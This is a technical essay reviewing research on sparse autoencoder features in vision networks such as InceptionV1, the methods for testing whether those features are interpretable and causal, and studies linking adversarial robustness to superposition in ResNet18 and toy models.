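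Researchers comparing features with neurons should sample both at random, after removing dead features. Chiaburu and colleagues instead scored the 200 features with the highest average activation, which leaves out rarer and possibly more specific ones. A random sample, however, gives a feature that hardly ever fires as much weight as one that fires constantly. Reporting a second average interpretability score, weighted by each feature's total activation, would show whether the features that account for most of the activation are also the interpretable ones.

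Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that their study needed about 86 neurons from each network to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 340 in each group.

The test should also cover the whole activation range, but percentiles don't work well for SAE features. If a husky feature fires only on photographs from one ImageNet class, its activation is zero on 99.9% of the collection, including at the 99th percentile, so the "strong" photograph in the harder version of the test wouldn't activate it. Sampling by equal intervals of activation, as Gorton did, avoids this problem. A participant could see one photograph from a given interval and another that doesn't activate the neuron or feature.

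The weakly activating reference images may favour neurons over SAE features. A neuron's value before the ReLU can be strongly negative, so its lowest images may share something that helps people choose. An SAE feature with a ReLU has a minimum of zero and reaches it on most photographs, so its lowest images are an arbitrary selection. Using photographs with zero activation for both, and measuring neurons after their ReLU, would remove this advantage. Showing crops around the place where the neuron or feature activates would also help, because averaging over the whole grid favours textures that fill the image over small objects.

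Finally, the test needs a random baseline. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), most directions calculated from the weights of a small language model, Pythia 125M, were no more interpretable than random ones. A newer way of reading the directions produced higher scores, but it also raised the scores of randomly generated weights, so the improvement would have looked far greater than it was without the random baseline.

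For an SAE, one could build the baseline by replacing every encoder row with a random direction and adjusting each bias so that the new feature fires as often as the one it replaces. Matching the firing rates matters because a rare feature's examples come from a more extreme part of its range. If random features scored as well as trained ones, the interpretability would come from the layer and the photographs rather than from the SAE's training. Korznikov and others (2026) compared SAEs with random baselines, and Chiaburu and colleagues cite them among the researchers who question how reliable SAE features are.

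The results from the untrained ResNet50 suggest training an SAE on a copy of the network with random weights as another control. This would test whether the features depend on what the network learned or only on patterns already present in photographs, whereas random directions in the trained network test whether the SAE found anything special in it. K-means should also be in the comparison, since it beat the SAE in the one test that included both.

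Such a study would cost only about $3,600 if it tested 340 neurons, 340 SAE features and 340 random directions on people at the price estimated for GoogLeNet. InceptionV1's neurons already score so well that the averages might still be close, so it would be worth testing the hardest neurons separately. The 42 GoogLeNet neurons selected using the machine score had an average score of only 0.63. For each of them, researchers could take the SAE features that contribute most to its activation and ask people to predict those instead. If the features were no easier to predict than the neurons, it would be hard to argue that neuron decomposition makes InceptionV1 easier to understand.

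## Whether the features cause what the network does

A feature can be easy to interpret and still have no influence on the network's predictions. InceptionV1 calculates its 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of the channel averages in layer mixed5b. That layer has 1,024 channels in the published design, so at least 24 of its dimensions can't affect any score. If a feature fired on every husky and nothing else, but its direction lay entirely within those dimensions, removing it would leave every prediction unchanged.

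Someone who says that a network "uses" a feature could mean several things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature correlates with a concept. | Photographs, synthetic images or class labels showing when the feature fires |
| Changing the feature alters the output. | An intervention that changes the feature but not the photograph, and has more effect than comparable changes to other directions |
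| The network computes with the feature as a unit. | Signs that later layers read the feature's whole direction as one quantity |

Nearly all the published evidence on InceptionV1's SAE features is correlational. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that such evidence doesn't establish that features contribute causally to what a network does.

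An intervention doesn't settle whether the network uses the feature as a unit either. In the earlier example of a double-curve neuron, a left curve produced the activation vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose a later neuron has a weight of 1 on the second of these three neurons and 0 on the other two. Removing the whole left-curve feature lowers the later neuron's input by 0.8, but so does silencing the second neuron alone. Removing the feature therefore has an effect even though the later neuron depends only on the second neuron. A researcher would have to change parts of the feature's direction separately to find this out.

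### What researchers showed for the curve neurons

The curve neurons of mixed3b come closest to meeting all these standards. *Curve Circuits* traces how the network builds them from earlier neurons. Gabor filters in the first layers feed rough line detectors, which feed clearer line detectors in conv2d2 and early curve detectors in mixed3a. The curve neurons in mixed3b then combine the lines and early curves.

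At each position in its filter, a curve neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect lines running along the curve at that point. For an arch, these lines rise on the left, are level in the middle and fall on the right. The ten curve neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, so the same explanation applies to all of them.

The researchers then tested the explanation by building curve detectors themselves. Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. This was a "clean room" reimplementation, made without copying the learned weights. When the researchers showed artificial curves to both sets of neurons, the hand-written neurons' responses approximated those of the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

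According to summaries of this work, the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. The filter sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published imply that all the paths from the image to the ten curve neurons contain about 300,000 weights, so the circuit would include about a sixth of them. Some of the remaining weights probably help with colour and texture, because the hand-written detectors handled these less well than the originals did.

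The hand-written neurons show that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect artificial curves. Different weights can produce similar responses, so the evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm comes from its learned weights. Matching responses also don't guarantee that later layers could work with the hand-written neurons. To test this, one could put those neurons into InceptionV1 and measure how many photographs it still classifies correctly.

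Olah also describes an intervention in which removing a neuron that detects heads and necks facing right caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is more informative than a general loss of accuracy, which almost any damage could cause, because the neuron's label predicts which photographs the network should misclassify. The slide doesn't include error rates or results for animals facing left.

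### The weight between two features

To study circuits of SAE features in the same way, researchers need a weight between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next. For feature i in the earlier layer and feature j in the later one, it is:

Vᵢⱼ(Δ) = wⱼ · W(Δ) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of the earlier feature, and W(Δ) is the matrix of convolution weights at spatial offset Δ, with a column for each earlier neuron and a row for each later one. wⱼ is the later feature's encoder row, which determines what makes that feature fire. Bozoukov takes his version of the formula from Olah and colleagues. Because he ties his encoder to his decoder, wⱼ is also the later feature's direction. In an SAE with separate weights, like Gorton's, the two can differ, and using the direction in place of wⱼ would give a different answer.

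Suppose each layer has two neurons, the earlier feature has direction (0.6, 0.8), and the later feature has encoder row (0.8, 0.6). At one offset, the later layer's first neuron has weights (1, 0) and its second has weights (−1, 1). The earlier feature then adds 0.6 to the first neuron and −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 to the second. The weight between the features at that offset is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.6.

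A 5x5 filter has 25 weights for each pair of features, one per offset, and their arrangement matters. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) shows that a car neuron responds to windows above wheels. Adding the weights over all offsets would give the same totals for a neuron that detects upside-down cars.

The formula is only approximate because of the ReLU. In the example, suppose other features add −0.5 to the second later neuron. With the earlier feature present, this neuron's input is −0.3, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the earlier feature affects the later one only through the first neuron. Its actual effect is 0.48 instead of 0.6, and it could differ with other inputs.

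Inception blocks also have a ReLU inside the 3x3 and 5x5 branches, after the 1x1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. *Visualizing Weights* recommends skipping the reduced channels, which are often polysemantic, by multiplying the weights before and after them and ignoring the ReLU. This gives "expanded weights" between the wider layers.

Expanded weights can hide a strong connection because they ignore the ReLUs between layers. The neuron mixed3b/n/345 detects boundaries where fine texture meets smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A simple version would add two detectors, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), where a and b are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. The sum is the size of the difference between a and b. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (a − b) + (b − a) = 0, as if texture had no effect. *Visualizing Weights* reports this kind of cancellation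 between conv2d2/n/89 and the boundary neuron. One of its remedies is to calculate the gradient for a particular image, because the image determines which ReLUs are active.

Max-pooling causes a different problem, because it picks the largest value separately for each channel. Suppose one position has the activation vector (0.6, 0) and its neighbour has (0, 0.8). The pooled vector is (0.6, 0.8), which matches the earlier feature perfectly although neither position did. Pooling can therefore create a feature from unrelated parts, and no fixed weight describes this effect. InceptionV1 pools between mixed3b and mixed4a, between mixed4e and mixed5a, and in one branch of every block.

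Finally, a large weight may have no practical effect. Bozoukov's SAEs for mixed4b and mixed4c have 8,192 features each, so there are about 67 million pairs at every offset. Since feature directions overlap, some large weights will connect unrelated features by accident. If the earlier feature is never active when the later one could fire, the connection doesn't matter. Multiplying each weight by the earlier feature's activation on real photographs helps remove such pairs, though it ignores the ReLUs.

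### Proposed feature circuits

Researchers have proposed two feature circuits in InceptionV1, both in its later layers. According to Bozoukov, Gorton used SAEs to find one between mixed5a and mixed5b. Those layers are a good choice because they have the same grid size, and a researcher could follow a connection from a mixed5a feature through the class weights to a prediction. The 5x5 weights in mixed5b cover 25 offsets, but their spatial pattern is simpler because they form horizontal bands, varying more from row to row than within a row. Bozoukov cites the circuit as a sign that SAEs are effective for finding circuits, but he doesn't give its weights or any ablation results.

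His own circuit is the chain from mixed4b to mixed4d mentioned earlier. In it, features for animals facing left and animals facing right lead to the animal-face feature in mixed4c, which leads to a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and the two for dog legs. He mentions the weight formula as one way to find such connections and also describes an ablation procedure:

1. Find the activation vector most closely related to the feature.
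2. Ablate that vector.
3. Find the activation vector in the next layer that changes the most.
4. Use cosine similarity to find the feature most closely related to that vector.

Bozoukov doesn't say which method produced the chain, and he reports neither weights nor the size of any change.

The ablation procedure is a reasonable way to look for candidates, but it would find a "connection" for almost any feature, because some vector in the next layer always changes the most and some feature is always the most similar to it. In a space of 512 dimensions, the best match among 8,192 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.17. This baseline is probably higher for real features, because activations after a ReLU are never negative and so tend to point in similar directions.

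With k = 32, ablating a whole activation vector also removes up to 32 active features at that position, along with whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Any of these could have caused the change in mixed4c.

The last step can pick the wrong feature even if the ablation works as intended. Suppose the vector in the next layer is (3, 1), and ablation changes it to (3, 0). Only the feature along (0, 1) has changed. But the original vector has cosine similarity 0.95 with (1, 0) and 0.32 with (0, 1), so the procedure would select the feature that stayed the same. Comparing the features with the change, (0, −1), would find the right one if the researcher ignored the sign.

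*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a bug caused by matching features on the absolute value of cosine similarity. The absolute value is enough to find a correlation, but the steering code assumed that every match was positive, so it pushed some features in the wrong direction.

A more direct method would be to remove one mixed4b feature from the activation vectors, run the next block, and use the mixed4c SAE's encoder to measure the change in every mixed4c feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* proposes a useful summary, "ablation specificity", which divides the drop in the intended target by the average change in all other features. A ratio near 1 means that the removal affected the target no more than it affected other features on average.

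For InceptionV1, the average should include only mixed4c features that are active on the photograph before or after the ablation. At any position, at least 8,160 of the 8,192 features are zero, and most would stay zero, so including them would make nearly any change look specific.

Such a test would also help evaluate Bozoukov's suggestion, based on the similarity of features in the two layers, that something like a "copy gate" passes features from mixed4b to mixed4c. Mixed4c could instead detect animals facing left by combining other mixed4b features. If it copies mixed4b's detector for them, removing that detector should bring the mixed4c feature's activation close to zero on the same photographs.

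### Removing features from an aircraft classifier

The most detailed intervention on SAE features in a convolutional classifier is in Sharma's small project on aircraft. Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny on 10,000 photographs of 70 aircraft families, and the network classified 92.2% of the test photographs correctly. Sharma then trained an SAE on the network's final stage and chose eight of the SAE's 8,192 features to ablate. These features had recognisable subjects, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

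For each feature, Sharma took the 50 test patches that activated it most strongly. Sharma blurred the photograph, either at the patch itself or over the 3 by 3 block of patches around it, and separately set the feature to zero inside the network, either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions on the grid. The controls were blurring random patches in the same photographs and setting random features to zero.

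The main measures are the logit of the correct class (its score before conversion to a probability) and the margin, which is that logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The table shows averages over the eight features, with the random control in brackets.

| Change | Drop in logit | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 (0.080) | 0.623 (0.110) | 1.5% (0.5%) |
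| Blur 3 by 3 patches | 4.503 (1.074) | 4.909 (1.106) | 22% (4.5%) |
| Zero the feature at one position | 0.007 (0.000) | 0.007 (0.000) | 0% (0%) |
| Zero the feature everywhere | 0.098 (0.000) | 0.113 (0.001) | 0% (0%) |

Removing a feature had a real but small effect. The resulting margin drop of 0.113 lowers the odds of the correct class against its closest rival by about 11%. Blurring the region where the feature fired had a much larger effect, a drop of 4.909, which divides those odds by about 135. The feature whose removal had the greatest effect fired most strongly on Boeing 747s, and removing it lowered the margin by only 0.352.

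Sharma concludes that the features identify regions that matter for the prediction but that no single feature decides it, probably because the classifier combines evidence from many features and positions. That is plausible, but the study's design makes small effects likely for other reasons too.

The network averages the 49 positions before classifying, so zeroing a feature at one position changes the average by only a forty-ninth of that feature's contribution there. Almost any feature would therefore have little effect under this test.

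Zeroing a feature everywhere had 14 times the effect of zeroing it only at its strongest position. If the class scores respond roughly in proportion to such small changes, the feature's total activation over the grid must be about 14 times its peak. These features therefore seem to fire across much of the photograph, whereas a landing-gear detector should fire at only a few positions. This casts some doubt on the features' labels.

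The SAE may also not be very sparse, though Sharma doesn't report L0. Sharma's loss is the mean squared error plus 0.01 times the mean feature activation. If these are plain averages over 768 channels and 8,192 features respectively, this corresponds to an L1 coefficient of about 0.0009 in the formula given earlier. That coefficient looks weak for features whose activations fell by 1.6 on average when the surrounding region was blurred. If hundreds of features are active at each position, each one will carry only a small part of the evidence, regardless of how the classifier works.

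The controls are weaker than they look. Most features in a sparse dictionary are already at zero on any given patch, so setting a random one to zero usually does nothing, which could explain why the random ablations had almost no effect. A better control would be to ablate another feature that is active at the same position and contributes a vector of similar length. Similarly, random patches for blurring will often show sky or runway, while the chosen patches tend to show aircraft. Blurring random patches of the aircraft instead would test whether the features find especially important regions.

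Sharma acknowledges that the eight features were hand-picked and may not represent the dictionary. The study covers one network, one dataset and one SAE, and an earlier version was part of the requirements for a bachelor's degree. The test set has about 1,000 photographs, or 14 per class on average. For three of the features, all 50 of the strongest patches came from a single class, so many of those patches probably come from the same photographs. The study is still useful because Sharma reports small effects plainly and separates the effect of removing a feature from the damage caused by the SAE's reconstruction.

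Comparable results for InceptionV1 don't seem to exist. Neither Gorton's paper on the early layers nor Bozoukov's on the later ones reports how the class scores change when an SAE feature is removed.

### A more specific prediction

If a feature's label is right, it should predict how the network's output will change when the feature is altered, so this is worth testing along with the size of the effect. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) show this on image transformers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 11 of a CLIP transformer and found a feature that fired on blue feathers. When they reduced this feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

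This is better evidence than a drop in confidence alone, because many kinds of damage would lower the classifier's confidence in "blue jay", but few would make it predict that particular species.

In their other main example, they trained a simple classifier to label each patch of a scene from the activations of the transformer DINOv2, then suppressed a sand feature in every patch. The labels of patches that had been classified as sand changed to "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed. If suppressing the feature had also changed tree labels to building labels, it would have been a poor candidate for a sand feature.

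Stevens and colleagues present these results mostly as individual pictures, and they found the features by hand. They don't report how often suppressing the blue-feather feature produces a sensible alternative species, or how often an equally large change in a random direction does. The examples therefore illustrate a good experimental design more than they show how reliable SAE features are.

A similar experiment could test the husky feature in InceptionV1. Suppressing a feature for a husky's facial markings should shift predictions towards breeds with a similar build but different markings, and have little effect on photographs of cars. A researcher could list the expected breeds before testing several hundred new photographs.

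### What happens to the reconstruction error

To change a feature, researchers encode the activation vector x, edit the feature's activation, and decode the result. The output then contains both the intended edit and the SAE's reconstruction error. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by calculating the error beforehand, e = x − x̂, and adding it back after the edit. If they change feature i from fᵢ to fᵢ′, the final vector is:

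x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ

If the autoencoder's reconstruction error is kept, setting a feature to zero subtracts only that feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the original vector. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a study of language models, keeps the error in all its interventions.

If the SAE shrinks its activations, keeping the error means that ablating a feature removes only part of it. In the earlier example, the input was 2d₂ but the feature fired at only 1.5. Subtracting 1.5d₂ leaves 0.5d₂, a quarter of the original amount, so the ablation can have too little effect.

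Leaving the error out, as Sharma did, removes that remainder, but it also removes everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct. To account for this, Sharma compared each ablation with a reconstruction in which every feature stayed on. This correction is sensible if the reconstruction is good, but if it is poor, the experiment measures how a feature affects a network that is already working badly.

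Another option is to remove everything along the feature's direction by computing x − (x · dᵢ)dᵢ, where dᵢ has length 1. This removes all of 2d₂, but it can also change the vector when the feature is absent. If only feature 1 of the three-direction dictionary is present, x is (1, 0) and its inner product with d₂ is −0.5, so "removing" feature 2 adds 0.5d₂ and changes x to (0.75, 0.433).

### Edits outside the normal range

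Subtracting a feature can produce activations that no photograph would, and the network may respond strangely to them. InceptionV1's activations are never negative after a ReLU, but if the activation vector is (0.2, 0.9) and the feature contributes (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the feature leaves (−0.4, 0.1). A later neuron with a weight of −1 on the first channel would then receive +0.4 from that channel, which could never happen on a real image. Setting negative values to zero avoids this, but then the edit no longer removes exactly the feature's contribution.

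*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* distinguishes zero-ablation, which sets a feature to zero, from mean-ablation, which sets it to its average. Zero is a normal value for a feature that rarely fires, but it is unusual for one that is active almost everywhere, as Sharma's may be. Mean-ablation is a less drastic change for such a feature.

Steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector, carries a greater risk of taking the network outside its normal range because the researcher chooses how much to add. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language-model features, sets the amount from each feature's peak activation and acknowledges that this takes the model outside that range. In an image network, a feature may reach its peak on one patch of one photograph. Adding that much at every position would produce a combination of activations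 unlike that from any real image.

Making smaller changes to a feature is safer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* shifts activations up and down along a feature's direction by a quarter of the standard deviation of the feature's score, then divides the difference between the two outputs by the distance between the two shifted points. This estimates how sensitive the output is to the feature near its ordinary value, but not what would happen if the feature were removed.

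### Features that cover for one another

Removing one feature can have little effect because others carry the same information. Suppose an SAE has curve features 45 degrees apart and a curve lies midway between two of them. Both fire, and after a researcher removes one, the other still provides half of the original signal in the curve's direction. If that is enough to make a later neuron fire, the removal may change nothing, even though the network depends on curves.

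*Many Are My Names* gives this as a reason for preferring steering to ablation. It adds that a language model can recover information removed from one token by reading it from another. The same could happen in InceptionV1, since neighbouring grid positions receive input from overlapping parts of the photograph. Removing a feature at every position addresses this problem, but not the overlap between features.

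The remedy for split features is to remove the whole group, which Sharma suggests for future work. In InceptionV1, the curve features would be a good group to start with, because their tuning to artificial curves shows which ones overlap. One could remove them one at a time and then together. If the joint effect were much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the features would probably be compensating for one another when removed singly.

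### Whether any other direction would do

Controls matter more when a group of features is removed, because removing enough of an activation vector will damage any classifier. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) set the most active SAE features of a CLIP transformer to zero, or reversed their signs, and took the sharp fall in accuracy as confirmation that the features are essential for classification. But the most active features usually account for much of the vector, so the result would be similar for many dictionaries, even ones with meaningless features.

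A fair control for removing a feature subtracts a vector of the same length in another direction. Random directions can serve as a first control, but they may be too weak in InceptionV1 because they spread over channels that are inactive on the image and push many of them below zero. The directions of other features active at the same position are a stricter control. For a group of features, the control should contain the same number of features and remove about the same amount of activation.

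The average effect can also hide effects that differ in direction from one photograph to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites earlier findings that steering a language model sometimes moves its output opposite to the intended direction. If removing a husky feature lowered the husky score on half the photographs and raised it on the rest, the average change might be close to zero even though every score changed.

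## What adversarial images show about superposition in ResNet18

Much of the reason for using SAEs is superposition, in which a layer has more features than neurons. Without it, there would be less reason to give an SAE a dictionary several times the layer's width. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, because that would require knowing the network's true features. Gorton and Lewis instead measured it indirectly, by how accurately an SAE can reconstruct a layer's activations.

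Researchers used ResNet18 to test a prediction about adversarial images, which are changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. If superposition makes these errors possible, networks trained to resist them should have less superposition, and a sparse autoencoder should reconstruct their activations more accurately.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a curve feature has an inner product of 0.05 with 200 other features and −0.05 with another 200. If one of these 400 features changes by 0.05, the reading for the curve changes by only 0.0025. If all 400 change by 0.05 with random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the reading typically changes by about 0.05. But if each change has the same sign as its inner product, the contributions add up to 1, as much as a real curve of strength 1 would add.

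A negative bias protects against ordinary interference but not against adversarial interference. A bias of −0.2 would remove the 0.05 of ordinary interference but leave 0.8 of the false curve. The false activation then passes to the next layer, where the same thing can happen again. A real attack is more constrained than this example because it changes pixels and can't set 400 features independently.

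Elhage and colleagues found this effect in their toy models. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial images in practice, since there are compelling theories that don't involve it. For example, Ilyas and others argued in 2019 that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but that tiny changes can alter. On that view, the vulnerability comes from the features the network has learned, regardless of how it stores them.

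### Superposition and robustness in a toy model

Gorton and Lewis extended the toy experiments by training 30 models that store 100 features in 20 dimensions, using data of varying sparsity. They then attacked each model with changes to its inputs that were a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other.

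Varying the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which makes the models harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained new models at the same sparsity levels using adversarial training, which mixes clean and attacked inputs. These models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one.

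This is good evidence that superposition and robustness affect each other in toy models. Even there, the amount of superposition doesn't fully explain robustness, since the robust models were often more robust than their features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that which features overlap also matters. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, but could eliminate superposition only with attacks 80% as large as the input, which are not slight changes.

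### Reconstructing robust and ordinary networks

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 classifiers that Salman and others had trained on ImageNet in 2020. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with changes of size 1, 3 or 5, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. On a 224 by 224 image with colour values from 0 to 1, a change of size 5 alters each value by about 1.3% of the range on average.

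SAEs were trained on the outputs of each ResNet18's four stages, which are groups of layers. Each network's activations were standardised using its own mean and standard deviation, so that differences in scale wouldn't affect the comparison of reconstruction errors. With TopK SAEs at k = 8, 16 and 32, the more robust networks consistently had lower reconstruction error at the same k.

The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the usual widths of ResNet50. Those of ResNet18 are 64, 128, 256 and 512. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives 512 for the final representation in ResNet-18 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Either the widths of 256 to 2,048 are a mistake or the networks weren't ResNet18s. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks holds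 either way, provided they all had the same architecture. But with an expansion factor of 8, the last stage's dictionary could have 4,096 features or 16,384, and anyone repeating the work would need to know which.

### Does lower error mean less superposition?

Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the SAE's error, but a small example suggests one. In this example, two layers each have four neurons and no superposition. In the first layer, four features each have their own neuron and often occur together. In the second, all four neurons carry the same single feature. With k = 1, an SAE can reconstruct the second layer perfectly, but it misses much of the first whenever several features are active. The error therefore depends on how many features are active at once and how correlated the neurons are, as well as on how much the features overlap. The survey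 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that accurate reconstruction alone can't distinguish between different explanations of the same activations.

Adversarial training could plausibly make activations simpler in this way. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes toy models trained on data with 70 known non-robust features. With adversarial training, the model dropped exactly 70 features at every level of sparsity, even where an ordinary model kept every feature, so lack of room wasn't the reason. If ResNet18 does something similar, its SAE has fewer features to reconstruct. Superposition would also fall, but only because the network had discarded non-robust features, so the fall wouldn't show that superposition had made the network vulnerable.

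In a footnote, Gorton and Lewis reply to this kind of objection by appealing to the philosopher Karl Popper. They argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone can think of another explanation afterwards. That is fair up to a point, but the result is less surprising than it might have been. Researchers already knew that adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to interpret, and simpler activations would be consistent with that.

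The measures used may not capture everything that matters, and adversarial images may fool networks for several reasons. Nobody can change the amount of superposition in a real network and observe the effect on its robustness, so we don't know how much superposition contributes.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) offers some support for the basic finding. It compared matched SAEs on a robust and an ordinary model, using the "residual stream" entering block 8. That term usually refers to transformers, so the result is indirect evidence for convolutional networks. The SAEs' error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and the ranges for three training runs didn't overlap. With normalised activations, the gap in one run was about 12%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how one measures the error.

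### More active features on attacked images

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images, averaging each count over 100,000 images. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features that have little to do with the photograph. The study used FGSM, which changes the image in a single step, and PGD, a stronger attack that takes many small steps.

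| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

These counts presumably come from the SAEs with an L1 penalty that Gorton and Lewis also trained, since a TopK SAE with k = 32 can't have 126 active features. The original plot of the comparison exaggerated the differences because of a bug, which they corrected in September 2025. The paper's text still describes the FGSM increase as staying similar through stage 3, but in the table it is only 10% in stage 2 and 3% in stage 3.

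The large jump from 126 to 351 under PGD could have causes other than interference. The SAE learned its biases from ordinary activations, and attacked images may produce activations unlike those. Since each bias sets a fixed threshold, an attack that only lengthened the activation vectors could switch on many features without changing the mixture of features in the layer. An attack with many steps often makes a classifier very confident in the wrong class, so unusually large activations in the last stage wouldn't be surprising.

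The FGSM results also fit poorly with the interference explanation. FGSM usually fools undefended networks on many photographs, yet it hardly changed the feature count in stage 4. If it fooled these networks too, they misclassified images with almost no additional features. Gorton and Lewis don't report how often either attack succeeded. Splitting the counts by whether the attack worked would help, as would a comparison with random noise of the same size.

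Stevinson and colleagues used such a noise control in a preliminary study of a CLIP image transformer. They also checked whether an SAE keeps the part of the activations that makes an attack work. They chose images that the transformer classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it, then replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. In layers 2, 5 and 8, accuracy on the attacked images stayed at 1% or 2%. In layer 11 it rose to 11%, while accuracy on the clean images fell from 100% to 86%. So the SAEs mostly preserved the effect of the attack, but a reconstruction can do that and still use too many features.

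### An opposite result in the late layers

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the same prediction with another gauge and got a more complicated answer. They trained an SAE on each layer and calculated pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to feature i. The number of "effective features" is then:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

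In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers and increased it by up to four times in the late layers. The late increase vanished when the network had a quarter of its usual width. In smaller networks, adversarial training tended to add features when the task was easy or the network wide, and to remove them when the task was hard or the network narrow. Bereska and colleagues think networks with spare capacity resist attacks by adding features, while networks without it have to prune them.

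This result contradicts any general rule that robust networks have less superposition. It may not contradict the ImageNet result, because a ResNet18 has much less spare capacity when it separates 1,000 classes than when it separates ten. The two metrics also measure different things, so a layer could have more effective features but a lower reconstruction error.

The count of effective features, F, may also depend on the scale of the activations. Bereska and colleagues used an L1 coefficient of 0.1 throughout and do not mention rescaling the activations, which Gorton and Lewis did. If adversarial training made the activations in late layers larger, the penalty would have suppressed fewer features, and F could have risen for that reason alone. Bereska and colleagues advise using their measure to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal count.

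They also measured clean and attacked images separately, and the gap varied unpredictably and was sometimes negligible. The large increase under PGD in ResNet18's last stage may therefore not be typical. Applying both papers' measures to the same ImageNet networks would show whether their results conflict.

### Overlap between classes

In a paper that first appeared in October 2025, Stevinson and colleagues studied the classifier's final weights, where each class has a known direction, so they did not have to find features. To move a photograph from "truck" to "car", an attack has to push the activation vector along the car direction minus the truck direction. This also changes every other class's score, by an amount that depends on how much that class's direction overlaps with that difference.

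In a toy classifier, real attacks closely matched those calculated from these overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the classifier had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

They then added a narrow layer before the final weights of real image classifiers, which forces the class directions to overlap. For each attack, they used the overlaps to predict its side effects on the other classes and correlated the predictions with the effects of the actual pixel changes. These are the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

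| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap, transformer | Correlation, transformer | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Transformer's accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that overlap affects how an attack changes the scores of the other classes, but they are weaker evidence that overlap makes the attack possible. Because the final layer is linear, pushing the activations from "truck" towards "car" will shift the other scores according to their overlaps, whatever allows a small change in the pixels to cause that push.

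Widening the layer from 2 to 10 cut the average overlap between class directions to a fifth, but accuracy under attack barely improved. As a share of the photographs that the transformer classified correctly before the attack, it fell from about 20% to 15%. This overlap therefore can't be the main reason these transformers are vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and they expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Interference in earlier layers could still matter, but the directions of the features there are unknown, so looking for it would again depend on SAEs or similar methods.
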